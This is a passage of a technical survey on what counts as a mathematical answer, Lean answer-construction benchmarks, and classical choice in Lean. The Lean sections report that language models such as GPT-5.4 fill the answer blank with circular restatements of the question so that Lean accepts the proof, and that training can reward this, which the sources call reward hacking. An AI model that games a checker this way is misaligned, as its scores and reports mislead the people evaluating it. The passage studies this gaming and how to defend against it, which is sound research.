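The first definition also depends on the fastest listing method anyone knows, so a formula can stop being an answer when someone invents a faster sieve. Wilf accepted this consequence, but Klazar (2018), in *What is an answer?*, wanted a definition that doesn't change over time. He also objects that the second definition ignores the length of the output. He calls a formula effective if it computes f(n) in a number of steps at most polynomial in the combined number of digits of n and f(n).

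An effective formula in Klazar's sense would have to find the nth prime in a number of steps polynomial in the number of digits of n, because the prime has only slightly more digits than n. No known method is nearly that fast, so Lagarias and Odlyzko's algorithm meets Wilf's standard but not Klazar's. Pak asks for something easier, an algorithm for π(n) whose running time grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. He thinks even this algorithm is unlikely to exist, since it's already hard to determine whether π(n) is odd or even.

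Klazar's definition also has a gap, because it accepts a formula even if the proof gives no way to compute the bound on its running time. He proves that every sequence of whole numbers in which each term is a fixed linear combination of earlier ones, such as the Fibonacci numbers, has an effective formula in his sense. But his bound is ineffective, like the constant in Siegel's theorem. He does give the algorithms themselves, and remarks that it would be ironic to prove only that efficient algorithms exist.

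### Combinatorial interpretations

Sometimes mathematicians have the numbers first and want to know what they count. The Catalan numbers 1, 2, 5, 14, ... come from the formula (2n)!/(n!(n+1)!), which doesn't obviously count anything. One interpretation is the number of orders in which 2n votes, n for each of two candidates, can be counted so that the first candidate is never behind. For n = 3 there are five such orders. But the set of whole numbers from 1 to 5 also has five members, and every sequence a_n of non-negative whole numbers has a trivial interpretation like this. Asking only for "a set with a_n members" therefore doesn't express what people want.

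*What is a combinatorial interpretation?* (Pak, 2022) proposes a condition from complexity theory, membership in the class #P. A function f is in #P if there is a polynomial-time checker that, for every input x, accepts exactly f(x) strings of polynomial length. For example, let h(G) be the number of Hamiltonian cycles in a graph G, which are loops that visit every vertex exactly once. Then h is in #P, because a checker can verify in polynomial time whether a given set of edges is such a loop.

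A precise condition makes it possible to argue that an interpretation doesn't exist. Pak's basic example is (h(G) − 1)², where h(G) is the number of Hamiltonian cycles in a graph G. This function is zero when h(G) = 1 and positive otherwise. If it were in #P, every graph with h(G) ≠ 1 would have a polynomial-length proof of that fact that we could check quickly. When there are at least two Hamiltonian cycles, we can show two of them. When there are none, nobody expects such a proof to exist in general, because it would imply that NP = coNP, which most experts think is false. Pak's conclusion therefore depends on unproved assumptions of this kind.

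The condition still allows the trivial interpretation whenever f is easy to compute, because the checker can compute f(x) and accept the numbers from 0 to f(x) − 1. Pak therefore suggests a stricter rule for sequences, under which checking an object of size n should need only about log n bits of memory. The votes satisfy this rule because the checker only has to keep two running totals.

Even this rule accepts answers that may disappoint the people who asked. The super Catalan numbers, (2m)!(2n)!/(m!n!(m+n)!), are always whole numbers, and Ira Gessel asked what they count. Combinatorialists have found natural interpretations in special cases, such as when m is at most 3. Pak shows that an argument of Gessel's gives objects that satisfy the stricter rule for all m and n. But these objects are long strings that record the steps of a recursive calculation, so we learn little from them about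 why the formula gives whole numbers.

### Insight without speed

A good interpretation can explain a pattern, and none of these conditions measure that. Srinivasa Ramanujan proved that p(4), p(9), p(14) and so on are all divisible by 5. Freeman Dyson suggested sorting the partitions by rank, which is the largest part minus the number of parts. For 4, the ranks are:

- 4: rank 3
- 3 + 1: rank 1
- 2 + 2: rank 0
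- 2 + 1 + 1: rank −1
- 1 + 1 + 1 + 1: rank −3

When divided by 5, these leave remainders of 3, 1, 0, 4 and 2, so each possible remainder occurs once. Dyson conjectured that the ranks always divide the partitions into five equal groups, and Oliver Atkin and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer later proved it. Under the #P definition, p(n)/5 already has an interpretation because it is easy to calculate, so there was nothing left to find. Pak acknowledges the view that an interpretation should explain why a result is true, but prefers a definition that depends only on the function, not on how anyone proved results about it.

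A faster method can even give less insight. One of the Rogers–Ramanujan identities says that n has as many partitions whose parts differ by at least 2 as partitions whose parts all end in 1, 4, 6 or 9. For n = 6 there are three of each. A computer can quickly match the two sets by listing each in order and pairing the partitions in the same position. But we can't prove that this leaves nothing over unless we already know that the sets are the same size. Adriano Garsia and Stephen Milne found a matching that does prove the identity, and Pak conjectures that it can take exponentially many steps.

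Formulas based on Wilson's theorem can also be interesting without being fast. In *Around Wilson's theorem*, Connes (2018) improves one of Willans's formulas. He shows that when x = π/2 and n is at least 2, the sum of sin²(x(k−1)!/k) for k from 1 to n, rounded down, is the number of primes up to n. He then considers other values of x. For almost every x, in the sense used in probability, the sum grows in proportion to n, far faster than the number of primes. But for a typical x in a different, topological sense, the ratio of the sum to the number of primes comes arbitrarily close to 1/2. The sum is not a practical way to count primes, but studying it led Connes to a new theorem.

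Approximations are another kind of useful answer that Wilf's test doesn't cover. The estimate n(log n + log log n − 1) gives about 15,441,000 for the millionth prime, which is 15,485,863. It isn't exact, but it shows how the primes thin out, which Willans's formula doesn't. *Software for enumerative and analytic combinatorics* (2016) treats exact and asymptotic answers as separate things to ask for.

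This is consistent with Wilf, who said he was setting aside estimates, divisibility and elegance to judge formulas only by how easily they let us calculate. But his test doesn't suit every request for a formula. Pak illustrates this with the Fibonacci numbers. The rule that each is the sum of the previous two defines them, a formula with powers of the golden ratio shows how fast they grow, and repeated squaring of a 2 × 2 matrix calculates the nth one in about log n multiplications. All three are correct, and which one answers "give a formula" depends on what the asker plans to do with it.

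## Determine-the-value problems in Lean: answers that repeat the question

Many competition problems ask for a number, a set or a function, together with a proof that it is right. These answer-construction problems are awkward to state in Lean. If the formal statement contains the answer, the solver doesn't have to find it, but if it leaves a blank, the solver can fill the blank with a restatement of the question. Language models do this often. In one experiment, Lean accepted answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 142 Putnam competition problems, but only 8 met the experimenters' rules for what an answer may contain.

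### Two accepted answers to one problem

Problem 8 of the 2026 AIME II, an American high-school competition, concerns a triangle ABC with AB = BC. Let I be the center of the circle that touches all three sides. The perimeters of ABC and AIC are in the ratio 125 : 6, and all the side lengths of both triangles are whole numbers. What is the smallest possible length of AB?

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean*, turn this into algebra. Let x be the length of AB, y the length of AC, and z the length of AI, which equals CI. Geometry gives z²(2x + y) = xy², and the ratio gives 6(2x + y) = 125(y + 2z). They use the name `Property` for the set of all x for which suitable y and z exist. The formal statement is then

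`∃ answer : ℕ, IsLeast Property answer`

which means that some whole number belongs to `Property` and no member of the set is smaller.

The expected answer is 245, with y = 10 and z = 7, which gives perimeters of 500 and 24. The two equations fix the proportions x : y : z at 245 : 10 : 7, so no smaller triangle has whole-number sides. The Lean proof reaches the same conclusion by brute force. It assumes that x is at most 244, deduces that y is at most 24 and z at most 11, and checks the combinations.

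Lean also accepts the answer `sInf Property`, its expression for the smallest element of `Property`, which just restates the question. The solver still has to prove that `Property` isn't empty, because Lean defines the smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers as 0. One example is enough, such as a triangle with sides 490, 490 and 20. But the solver never has to rule out smaller values of AB, which is the hard part of the problem.

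A circular answer can take even less work. Problem B2 of the 2023 Putnam asks for the smallest number of 1s in the binary form of 2023n for a positive integer n, and the answer is 3. GPT-5.4 filled the blank with the formal statement's own expression for that minimum instead of 3. Both sides of the equation were then identical, as with the limit of 2/n, and Lean accepted the proof.

### Find any, find all

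Sun and colleagues write such problems in a general form. X stands for what the problem gives, P(X) for the conditions on X, Y for what the solver must find, and Q(X, Y) for the condition Y must meet. The answer is a function Ψ of X.

- In a find-any problem, we need a Ψ such that, for every X with P(X), Q(X, Ψ(X)) holds.
- In a find-all problem, we need a Ψ such that, for every X with P(X) and every Y, Y belongs to Ψ(X) exactly when Q(X, Y) holds.

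The AIME problem is a find-any problem with no X. "Given a natural number n, find a prime greater than n" is a find-any problem in which X is n. One good answer is the smallest factor of n! + 1 that is greater than 1.

A circular answer to a find-any problem requires an existence proof. The solver can use classical choice to name "some prime above n" only after proving that one exists. That proof may be substantial mathematics, even though it doesn't produce the prime.

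In a find-all problem, the solver can restate the problem's condition as the answer, which leaves nothing to prove. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding all real x with x² = 4. Instead of {−2, 2}, the solver can answer {x | x² = 4}, the set of all x whose square is 4. The formal statement then becomes "x² = 4 if and only if x² = 4".

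Yes-or-no questions have the same weakness if the blank can hold any proposition. Suppose the formal statement is "the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when ___ is true". A solver can write "the Riemann hypothesis" in the blank and prove the result in one step. Many of the hardest open problems belong to the two kinds of question that are easiest to answer circularly.

### How people have stated these problems

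The simplest way to avoid circular answers is to write the correct answer into the statement and ask only for the proof. Most Lean benchmarks do this, including miniF2F, a widely used collection of competition and textbook problems. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discover and Prove*, call this Easy Mode. (They are a different group from the one that wrote *Beyond Theorem Proving*.)

Easy Mode can also weaken the question. Problem 2 of the 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad is to find all real x with √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/2. The answer is −1 ≤ x < 1 − √31/8. The miniF2F version requires only a proof that every solution lies in this range, not that every number in the range is a solution. The statement would still be true with the much wider range −1 ≤ x ≤ 3. Lean experts who re-examined miniF2F and FIMO, a set of 149 Olympiad-level problems, repaired about 15 statements in miniF2F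 and 20 in FIMO. Eight statements from each set had originally required a proof of a bound but not a proof that any value reaches it.

On Zulip, the community's chat forum, Lean users have discussed how to handle such problems. Joseph Myers took part in 2021, David Renshaw in 2023, and Mario Carneiro and Alex Kontorovich in 2025. The community calls the stricter alternative Hard Mode. A Hard Mode statement has two gaps, both marked "sorry", one for the answer and one for the proof. For example, if the problem asks for the integral of 1/(1 + x²) from 0 to 1, the solver should write π/4 in the first gap and then prove that the integral equals π/4.

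PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems written in Lean by hand, supports both kinds of evaluation, "with answer" and "no answer". Most developers choose "with answer", which is easier. Sun and colleagues counted 33 with-answer results and only 2 no-answer results on its Lean leaderboard. *Discover and Prove* adds Hard Mode versions of nearly 200 miniF2F problems and 70 FIMO problems, following conventions Myers had published for Olympiad statements.

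Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection uses `answer(sorry)` as a placeholder for the answer. Most of its problems are open, so there is usually no official answer to put in the statement or compare with a submission. Human mathematicians therefore have to judge each answer.

Having the answer in the statement helps a prover that must otherwise find it alone. In *Beyond Theorem Proving*, Liu and colleagues tested InternLM2.5-StepProver on 387 problems from a standard set. It proved 47.55% of them when the answer was given and solved 23.77% when it was not. But the gap is much smaller if a general language model looks for the answer first. On PutnamBench, the two-stage system in *Discover and Prove* solved 36 problems in Hard Mode, where it had to find the answers itself, while its prover alone solved 43 with the answers supplied. The general model found the right answer to 293 of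 the 340 problems that asked for one, so for this system the proof was usually the harder part.

### What models put in the blank

Sun and colleagues measured how often models exploit the blank. They gave formal statements with the answer missing to GPT-5.4 and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, an open model trained to write Lean proofs, and let each model try each problem several times. They then counted the problems for which Lean accepted any proof, and those for which the answer in an accepted proof was also admissible, meaning that it used only constants the setter had allowed. The problems came from PutnamBench and from MathArena, a collection of 2026 contest problems that neither model could have seen in training.

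| Model | Problems | Attempts at each | Admissible solutions | Other problems where Lean accepted a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75 from MathArena | 32 | 13 | 19 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 75 from MathArena | 32 | 7 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 346 from PutnamBench | 4 | 8 | 134 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 346 from PutnamBench | 32 | 7 | 99 |

Without the admissibility check, GPT-5.4 would have appeared to solve 41% of the PutnamBench problems instead of 2.3%. Sun and colleagues limited it to four attempts per problem because 32 would have cost about $1,400, so its count of 134 might well have been higher with more attempts.

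Some of the 134 answers may not be circular, since the check also rejects legitimate answers that use a constant missing from the list. Sun and colleagues inspected the admissible solutions by hand and found none circular or trivial, but they don't describe inspecting the rejected ones. Still, such a high proportion is hard to explain by missing constants alone.

Older results show the same pattern. *Beyond Theorem Proving* reports that the model LeanSTaR submitted proofs with the wrong kind of answer for 41% of the Putnam problems and solved none. In *Discover and Prove*, provers copied the problem's conditions into the answer so often that Liu and colleagues had to remove spurious proofs by hand from two comparisons.

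Both groups that built systems for Hard Mode avoid this by separating the search for an answer from the proof. In Sun and colleagues' system, GPT-5.4 writes Python programs to explore small cases and then proposes an answer, and Goedel-Prover tries to prove or disprove the statement with that answer filled in. The system found 303 correct answers on PutnamBench and 68 on MathArena, but produced both an admissible answer and a proof for only 17 and 18 problems, respectively.

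### Lists of allowed constants

Sun and colleagues' check collects the constants in the answer. For a function applied to arguments, it collects the function and the constants in each explicit argument. It also collects constants from definitions made within the answer, and ignores types and other constants that Lean inserts for its own use. The answer is admissible if every collected constant is on the problem's list.

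The lists depend on the competition and the kind of answer:

- AIME answers may contain only numerals. `sInf Property` uses ten constants, including addition, "there exists" and "smallest element", and nine of them are not allowed.
- Answers to the other MathArena problems may also use arithmetic, powers, square roots, π and exponentials.
- Putnam answers may use many more functions, such as factorials, logarithms, remainders and rounding. If the answer is a set or a function, the list includes suitable constants for writing one.

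These rules covered all 75 official MathArena answers but only 301 of the 346 official PutnamBench answers, so the default lists would have wrongly rejected the other 45. Sun and colleagues repaired the lists manually, allowing quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists") in 25 problems, set-builder notation such as {x | ...} in 20, unusual constants in 5 and sums or products in 3. Some problems needed more than one repair. The repairs relied on knowing the official answers, which isn't possible for an open problem.

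A list can also admit a bad answer. Problem A2 of the 1986 Putnam asks for the last digit of 10^20000/(10^100 + 3) after rounding down. The answer is 3, but a solver could write

`10^20000 / (10^100 + 3) % 10`

where `%` means "remainder on division by" and Lean rounds the division down automatically. Numerals, powers, addition, division and remainders are all on the Putnam list, so this restatement is admissible.

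Set-builder notation makes the problem worse. Take problem B1 of the 1980 Putnam, one of the 20 for which Sun and colleagues allowed it. The problem asks for which real numbers c the inequality (e^x + e^(−x))/2 ≤ e^(cx²) holds for all real x. The answer is c ≥ 1/2, which we can write as {c | c ≥ 1/2}. But a solver could also submit

{c | there is no x with e^(cx²) < (e^x + e^(−x))/2}.

Going by the published lists, the check allows every constant in this answer, so set-builder notation does let circular answers back in. The check can forbid "for all", but "there is no x for which it fails" means the same thing. The answer is the question with two negations added, so proving it correct takes about a line.

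This doesn't happen in every problem with set-builder notation. Problem A5 of the 2021 Putnam, also one of the 20, concerns the sum of the jth powers of the numbers from 1 to 2021 that share no factor with 2021. The task is to find every j for which this sum is a multiple of 2021. The answer is every j divisible by neither 42 nor 46. Sums are not on this problem's list, so the obvious restatement fails the check. In general, a circular answer passes the check when the list contains everything needed to write the question's condition.

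The setter could have closed the gap in B1 by writing the official answer as an interval, from 1/2 upwards, since the narrower list for sets already allows intervals. Sun and colleagues' system solved 17 PutnamBench problems, none of which is among the 45 with repaired lists, so this weakness doesn't undermine their results.

### Comparison with an official answer

*Beyond Theorem Proving* instead compares each submission with an official answer. Ordinary equality would accept `sInf Property`, since it does equal 245. Liu and colleagues therefore ask whether a short, fixed list of Lean's automatic tools can prove the two answers equal, a test they call restricted propositional equivalence. The tools simplify arithmetic and algebra, unfold definitions, and rewrite expressions using facts from Mathlib. They can show that [0, 1] and {x | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1} are the same answer, but should not be able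 to show that the smallest element of `Property` is 245, because that requires solving the problem.

The method was tested on 300 answers that language models had given to problems in ordinary language. A person had already marked each answer right or wrong, and another model translated the answers into Lean. The method accepted no wrong answers and 97.18% of the right ones. Its Cohen's kappa with the human markers was 0.9732, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

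That is impressive, but the models that wrote those 300 answers were not trying to get Lean to accept a proof, so few of the answers are likely to have restated the question. The figure shows that the method handles different ways of writing an ordinary answer, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the method catches restatements.

Failures in both directions are easy to construct. Suppose a problem asks for a Fermat number that isn't prime, and the official answer is 4,294,967,297, the case n = 5. A solver who submits the next Fermat number, 18,446,744,073,709,551,617 = 274,177 × 67,280,421,310,721, is also correct, but the method rejects this answer because it differs from the official one. The method suits questions with a single correct answer and find-all questions, where the complete set is unique.

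Suppose a problem asks for the remainder when 2^100 is divided by 7. The official answer is 2, and a solver submits `2^100 % 7`. Lean's arithmetic tool evaluates this immediately, so the method accepts it. It might also be acceptable under Wilf's criterion, which is based on how much work a formula takes to use, but a contest marker would still want 2.

The more serious limitation is that someone has to know the answer already. The method can therefore be used for benchmarks and for training on solved problems, but not for the open problems in Formal Conjectures.

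### Whole numbers and decimals only

Lin and colleagues use a stricter rule that doesn't need an official answer. In their system, a general model generates up to eight candidate answers, and a prover chooses among them and writes the proof. The prover may propose a different answer only if all the candidates are whole numbers or finite decimals, and its answer must also be a whole number or finite decimal. A numeral can't contain the problem's conditions, so the prover can't use one to restate the question.

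Even in this narrow form, being able to propose new answers helps. When none of the candidates was correct, it raised the share of statements proved in Lean from 6.6% to 22.3%.

The rule stops the prover from proposing many good answers, such as 1/3, √2 and {−2, 2}. When the correct answer is one of these, the prover can succeed only if the general model has already suggested it.

A wrong numeral can still be accepted if the formal statement is wrong. In an example from the paper, children share 12 candies and each gets 4, so there are 3 children. A program that translates problems into Lean left out the condition that each child gets 4, so the formal statement required only a number that divides 12. A solver can then give the non-circular answer 6 and prove that it satisfies the formal statement, even though it is wrong for the original problem.

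Lin and colleagues use this to find mistranslations. If a problem has only one answer and Lean accepts proofs for two different values, the formal statement must be wrong. Their method flagged 225 statements, 6.1% of those produced by three open translation models. Two other language models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, both classified 187 of the 225 as wrong and initially classified 17 as right. Both reversed their classification of all 17 when told that two values had passed. The method misses any wrong statement for which the prover finds only one acceptable value.

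### Answers that a computer can run

Another possible rule is to forbid noncomputable definitions, which Lean can't turn into a running program. This would exclude `sInf Property`, because Mathlib's definition of the smallest element of a set of natural numbers is noncomputable.

But it would also exclude π/4, since Mathlib's definition of π is noncomputable. It would even exclude 5/2 if the problem asks for a real number, because division of real numbers is also noncomputable in Mathlib. Problem setters would have to make exceptions for most ordinary calculus functions, and would end up with another list of allowed constants.

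Forbidding noncomputable definitions also fails to block the easiest circular answers to find-all problems with a set in the blank and yes-or-no problems with a proposition in it. Lean doesn't require the definition of {x | x² = 4} to be marked noncomputable, because a set in Lean is a condition, and conditions produce no code to run. The same is true of the proposition "the Riemann hypothesis".

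For find-any problems, a solver can sometimes replace the forbidden expression with a search. In the AIME problem, z must be smaller than y, and y smaller than 2x, so a program can test each x in finitely many steps. A search that tries x = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops at the first that works, is therefore a computable answer. It is better than `sInf Property` because running it would print 245. But if the smallest example had more than 300 digits, as the first crossing in Littlewood's problem may, the search would take too long to finish.

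### Asking a person

A person who inspects an answer only has to read the answer and the question, because Lean has already checked the proof, which may be thousands of lines long. Human inspection therefore takes much less work than ordinary refereeing, and for a few hundred answers it is probably the most reliable of these methods.

People can still disagree about what counts as a restatement. One example is the question of which odd primes divide some number of the form n² + 1. The usual answer is those that leave remainder 1 on division by 4. By a theorem of Fermat, "those that are the sum of two squares" is also correct. A marker might reject this second answer because it seems to replace one search for squares with another, although proving it takes real number theory. The same answer would be circular if the question had asked which odd primes are the sum of two squares, so we can't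 judge circularity from the answer alone.

Definitions can also mislead a reader. For the inequality from 1980, suppose someone submits {c | c ≥ κ}, and another file defines κ as the smallest constant that makes the inequality true. A hurried marker might take κ for a known constant, like Euler's γ. The automatic check would reject this answer because κ isn't on the list of allowed constants, so it makes sense to run that check first and have a person read what passes. Even experts miss errors, as they did when they wrote miniF2F and FIMO.

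### When the loophole becomes a training target

A circular answer inflates a benchmark score, but it can do more damage in training, where it changes what the model learns to do. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on whether Lean accepts the proof, {x | x² = 4} gets the same score as {−2, 2}. Lin and colleagues describe this as a cause of reward hacking, in which a model learns to get the reward without doing the intended task.

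Training is more likely to reinforce circular answers on hard problems. If every honest attempt at a problem fails and a single circular answer passes, only the circular answer is rewarded, so training will push the model towards it. The PutnamBench figures give an idea of the scale, although GPT-5.4 wasn't being trained in that experiment. If passing Lean's check had been rewarded, GPT-5.4 would have received a reward on 142 problems, and on 134 of them the rewarded answer would have been inadmissible.

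Training on ordinary proofs may encourage provers to give answers that repeat the question. In *Beyond Theorem Proving*, Liu and colleagues suggest that provers have learned to produce any expression of the required type. This works for proofs, since Lean treats all proofs of a statement as interchangeable. But it fails when the prover must supply a number or a set, because two expressions of the same type can differ greatly in how informative they are.

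They also tried making models reason forwards. The model starts from the problem's condition and derives consequences until it reaches an answer, such as "answer = 9". With this method, at most 1.03% of problems ended in an answer that didn't match the official one. But they used a different model for it, without special training, so the improvement may not come from the method alone. They also point out that a model can cheat by returning the original condition without deriving anything.

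Lin and colleagues build their restriction on new answers into the reward. An output with an invalid format or a forbidden shortcut scores 0, a valid output whose proof fails scores 0.1, and one that proves an answer scores 1. A proof that works for two different answers scores 2, because it often reveals a mistranslated problem. A model could hack this reward by listing 2 and 2.00 as different answers, so Lin and colleagues use algebra software to check that new values differ before counting them.

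When one model proposes answers and another proves them, the prover never sees a blank and so can't learn to exploit one. But if a developer trains the proposing model by rewarding it whenever the prover succeeds, that model would have the same incentive to restate the question, because circular answers are the easiest to prove. Its reward would then need a separate check on the form of the answer.

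## Classical choice and noncomputable definitions in proof assistants

Lean lets mathematicians turn any proof that something exists into a named object, even if the proof gives no way to find it. This relies on an axiom called classical choice, which most of Mathlib depends on. Lean can list the axioms behind a result, and it requires users to mark definitions it can't compile as `noncomputable`. Both checks are useful, but neither separates good answers from bad ones. For example, Mathlib's definition of π is marked `noncomputable`, while a search that would take hundreds of billions of years doesn't need the marker.

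### Propositions and data

Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 5 has type `Nat`, the type of natural numbers. A proposition such as "10 is even" is also a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. Propositions live in a separate universe called `Prop`, and Lean treats them differently from types that hold data, such as `Nat`. The Lean Language Reference's *Propositions* gives the rules, including these:

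- Any two proofs of the same proposition are interchangeable. This is called proof irrelevance.
- Compiled code contains no proofs.
- With minor exceptions, a program can't use a proof to produce data.

A user can prove "there is an n with P(n)" by supplying a witness and a proof that it satisfies P. But the statement is still a proposition, so a program can't extract the witness from the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Quantifiers* gives an example of a function that takes a proof of "there is a natural number x with x = x" and tries to return x. Lean rejects it with the message that `Exists` "can only eliminate into Prop". Unpacking the witness is allowed inside another proof, because the result is a proof rather than data. For example, if we know that some prime divides n, we can call it p and use it to prove that n isn't 1.

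Without this restriction, Lean would be inconsistent. For example, we can prove the statement "there is a prime that divides 10" with the witness 2 or the witness 5. By proof irrelevance the two proofs are equal, so a function that read back the witness would have to give the same result for both, and 2 would equal 5. When Zivota (2023), in *Getting a witness out of ∃*, asked other Lean users about the restriction, Kyle Miller replied that an early version of Lean 4 had a bug that let people read the witness through a different notation and so prove a false statement.

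Users who want to keep the witness can use a subtype instead. The subtype `{n : Nat // P n}` contains pairs, each made up of a number and a proof that it satisfies P. These pairs are data, so the pair with 2 differs from the pair with 5, and a program can read the number from either. The function `nextOdd` in The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* returns such a pair. Given k, it returns k if k is odd and k + 1 otherwise, together with a proof that the result is odd and equals one of the two. We can always turn a pair into a proof of existence by forgetting which number it contained, but getting a pair from a proof of existence generally requires an axiom.

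### Two witnesses and one chosen number

That axiom is

`axiom Classical.choice {α : Sort u} : Nonempty α → α`

Here `α` is any type, and `Nonempty α` is the proposition that `α` has at least one element. Given a proof of this, `Classical.choice` returns an element of `α`. Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Axioms and Computation* points out that the proof contains no information about how to find one, so the axiom can't be turned into a program.

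In practice people mostly use a version for existence statements:

`Exists.choose (h : ∃ a, p a) : α`

If `h` is a proof that something satisfies `p`, then `h.choose` is an object and `h.choose_spec` is a proof that this object satisfies `p`. Imperial College London's *The axiom of choice* demonstrates this with the polynomial x⁵ + x + 37. The fundamental theorem of algebra guarantees that it has a complex root, and `choose` picks one. The polynomial has five different roots, only one of them real (about −2.04), and we can't prove whether the chosen root is the real one.

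The primes that divide 10 show exactly how much we know about a chosen object. Here are two proofs of the same statement:

`theorem h2 : ∃ n : ℕ, n.Prime ∧ n ∣ 10 := ⟨2, by norm_num⟩`

`theorem h5 : ∃ n : ℕ, n.Prime ∧ n ∣ 10 := ⟨5, by norm_num⟩`

Lean treats `h2` and `h5` as equal, so `h2.choose` and `h5.choose` are the same number. Call it c. We can prove that c is prime and divides 10, so we can prove that c is 2 or 5. We can also prove anything else that is true of both, such as c < 6. But we can't prove c = 2, even though we supplied 2 in `h2`, and we can't prove c = 5 either.

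Beginners often expect the object chosen from an existence proof to be the one used in that proof. Fischer (2024), in *Proving properties of an existential witness*, wanted to show that the number chosen from a proof of "there is a c with a + b = c" is at least a. This can be proved because a + b is the only number that satisfies the condition. Eric Wieser explained that when more than one witness is possible, it is usually impossible to prove that the chosen object is the one used in the proof.

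### A definition for any specification

Choice therefore gives a general way to "construct" an object. The user states the properties the object must have, proves that something has them, and then defines the object as the result of `choose`. This definition takes one line, whatever the properties are.

Siegel's constant is a good example. Suppose a Lean file defines `Good ε C` to mean that C is positive and works as the constant in Siegel's bound, L(1,χ) > Cq^(−ε). Suppose it also contains a proof of Siegel's theorem under the name `siegel`:

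`theorem siegel (ε : ℝ) (h : ε > 0) : ∃ C : ℝ, Good ε C`

Then we can define the constant:

`noncomputable def siegelC (ε : ℝ) (h : ε > 0) : ℝ := (siegel ε h).choose`

Now `siegelC` is a real number that later theorems can mention, and `choose_spec` proves that it satisfies Siegel's bound. But we still know hardly anything about its size. The field with d = 163 has L(1,χ) ≈ 0.246, so for ε = 0.1 the constant must be less than 0.246 × 163^0.1, or about 0.41. We can't prove that it is larger than 10^(−100), because if some C satisfies the bound then so does every smaller positive number, and the axiom doesn't determine which of them `choose` returns.

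The new bounds from October 2026 don't change this. They let us calculate a constant that works, but they don't show that `siegelC` is at least that large. To use them, we would have to define the constant differently, for instance as the largest C for which L(1,χ) ≥ Cq^(−ε) always holds. That definition would still be noncomputable in Lean, but it would specify a single number, and the new papers would give lower bounds for it.

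### How choice implies excluded middle

Lean uses the axiom of choice to prove that every proposition is true or false, by an argument that Radu Diaconescu published in 1975. According to the blog post *Diaconescu's Theorem*, Nicolas Goodman and John Myhill found the argument independently in 1978, and Errett Bishop had already set it as an exercise in his 1967 book.

Let p be any proposition. The argument uses two conditions on a number x:

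- U(x): x = 1, or p is true.
- V(x): x = 0, or p is true.

Whatever p is, 1 satisfies U and 0 satisfies V. (Lean's own proof uses the propositions `True` and `False` where this one uses 1 and 0.)

1. Use choice to pick a number u that satisfies U and a number v that satisfies V.
2. By the definitions of U and V, either p is true, or u = 1 and v = 0.
3. Suppose p is true. Then every number satisfies both conditions. Lean treats two conditions as equal if exactly the same things satisfy them, and it treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so we have applied choice to the same input twice. Hence u = v.
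4. So if u = 1 and v = 0, then p can't be true. Therefore p is either true or false.

We could follow these steps with the Riemann hypothesis as p and learn nothing about whether it is true. We would learn something from the number u if we could calculate it, but choice gives no way to do that.

### Decisions that no program can make

To branch on a proposition p, an ordinary program has to determine which of "true" or "false" holds, not just know that one of them does. Lean's `Decidable` class represents this information as data. An element of `Decidable p` is either `isTrue` with a proof of p, or `isFalse` with a proof that p is false. For a comparison such as 3 < 5, Lean has a procedure that computes the correct element. For propositions without such a procedure, `Classical.propDecidable` uses choice to supply an element.

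With this, we can rewrite Jarden's proof about irrational powers so that it appears to give a specific number:

`open Classical in noncomputable def a : ℝ := if Irrational (√2 ^ √2) then √2 ^ √2 else √2`

This a is irrational, and a^√2 is rational. The definition doesn't need Kuzmin's theorem or any other way to determine which case holds. In *Beyond Theorem Proving*, Liu and colleagues try to prevent non-constructive proofs by making the solver commit to one expression for the answer and use it throughout the proof. This would stop the solver from answering √2 in one case and √2^√2 in the other. But the expression above combines both cases in a single answer, and Lean's rules alone don't exclude it.

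Classical decisions can be easy to overlook because Lean often finds the `Decidable` element automatically. The Lean Language Reference's *lean.dependsOnNoncomputable* gives this example, for a function f and a number y:

`if ∃ x, f x = y then y else f 0`

No program can evaluate this expression in general, even though it looks like ordinary code. Let f(n) be 1 if a given program halts within n steps and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1. Then the expression is 1 if the program ever halts and 0 if it never does, so evaluating it would solve the halting problem.

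The same shortcut would answer any "prove or disprove" exercise. Tao (2025), in *How to formalize "compute this expression" exercises?*, wrote such exercises as requests for an element of `Decidable Statement`, with a comment that the solution should begin with `isTrue` or `isFalse`. Without that instruction, a student could submit `Classical.propDecidable Statement` for every such exercise in the book, though Lean would still require them to mark each answer as noncomputable.

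### What the list of axioms shows

The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a result depends on, directly or through other results. For most of Mathlib, the list contains three axioms: `propext` (equivalent propositions are equal), `Quot.sound` (which lets users treat related objects as equal) and `Classical.choice`. Koenders (2020), in *Intuitionism in Lean*, notes that most of the library works in classical logic. Lean derives excluded middle from choice, so any proof that uses excluded middle has `Classical.choice` on its list.

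The list therefore doesn't help much in determining whether a proof provides a witness. A proof of the theorem about irrational powers that used the explicit pair √2 and log₂9 would almost certainly have the same list as Jarden's proof, because Mathlib's basic theory of real numbers already uses choice.

It also doesn't distinguish harmless uses of choice from uses that prevent a program from running. The list for `nextOdd` includes all three axioms because the tactics that proved its result correct used them. But the compiler deletes proofs, so the function runs normally and returns 5 for both 4 and 5. Of the three axioms, only choice can prevent Lean from producing code, and only when a definition uses it to obtain data. The others can interfere with evaluation inside the kernel. Theorem Proving in Lean 4 gives an example that wraps the number 0 in a step that relies on two functions being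 equal. The kernel can't simplify the expression to 0, but the compiled version prints 0.

If `#print axioms` lists neither `Classical.choice` nor any non-standard axiom, the proof hasn't used excluded middle. However, we can't require this in the formal statement. *Can you prove that a proof doesn’t use a specific axiom?* (2026) explains that Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as identical, so no condition expressed in Lean can hold for the constructive proofs and fail for the classical ones. `#print axioms` can tell them apart only because it inspects the stored proof from outside the logic.

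### What the noncomputable marker shows

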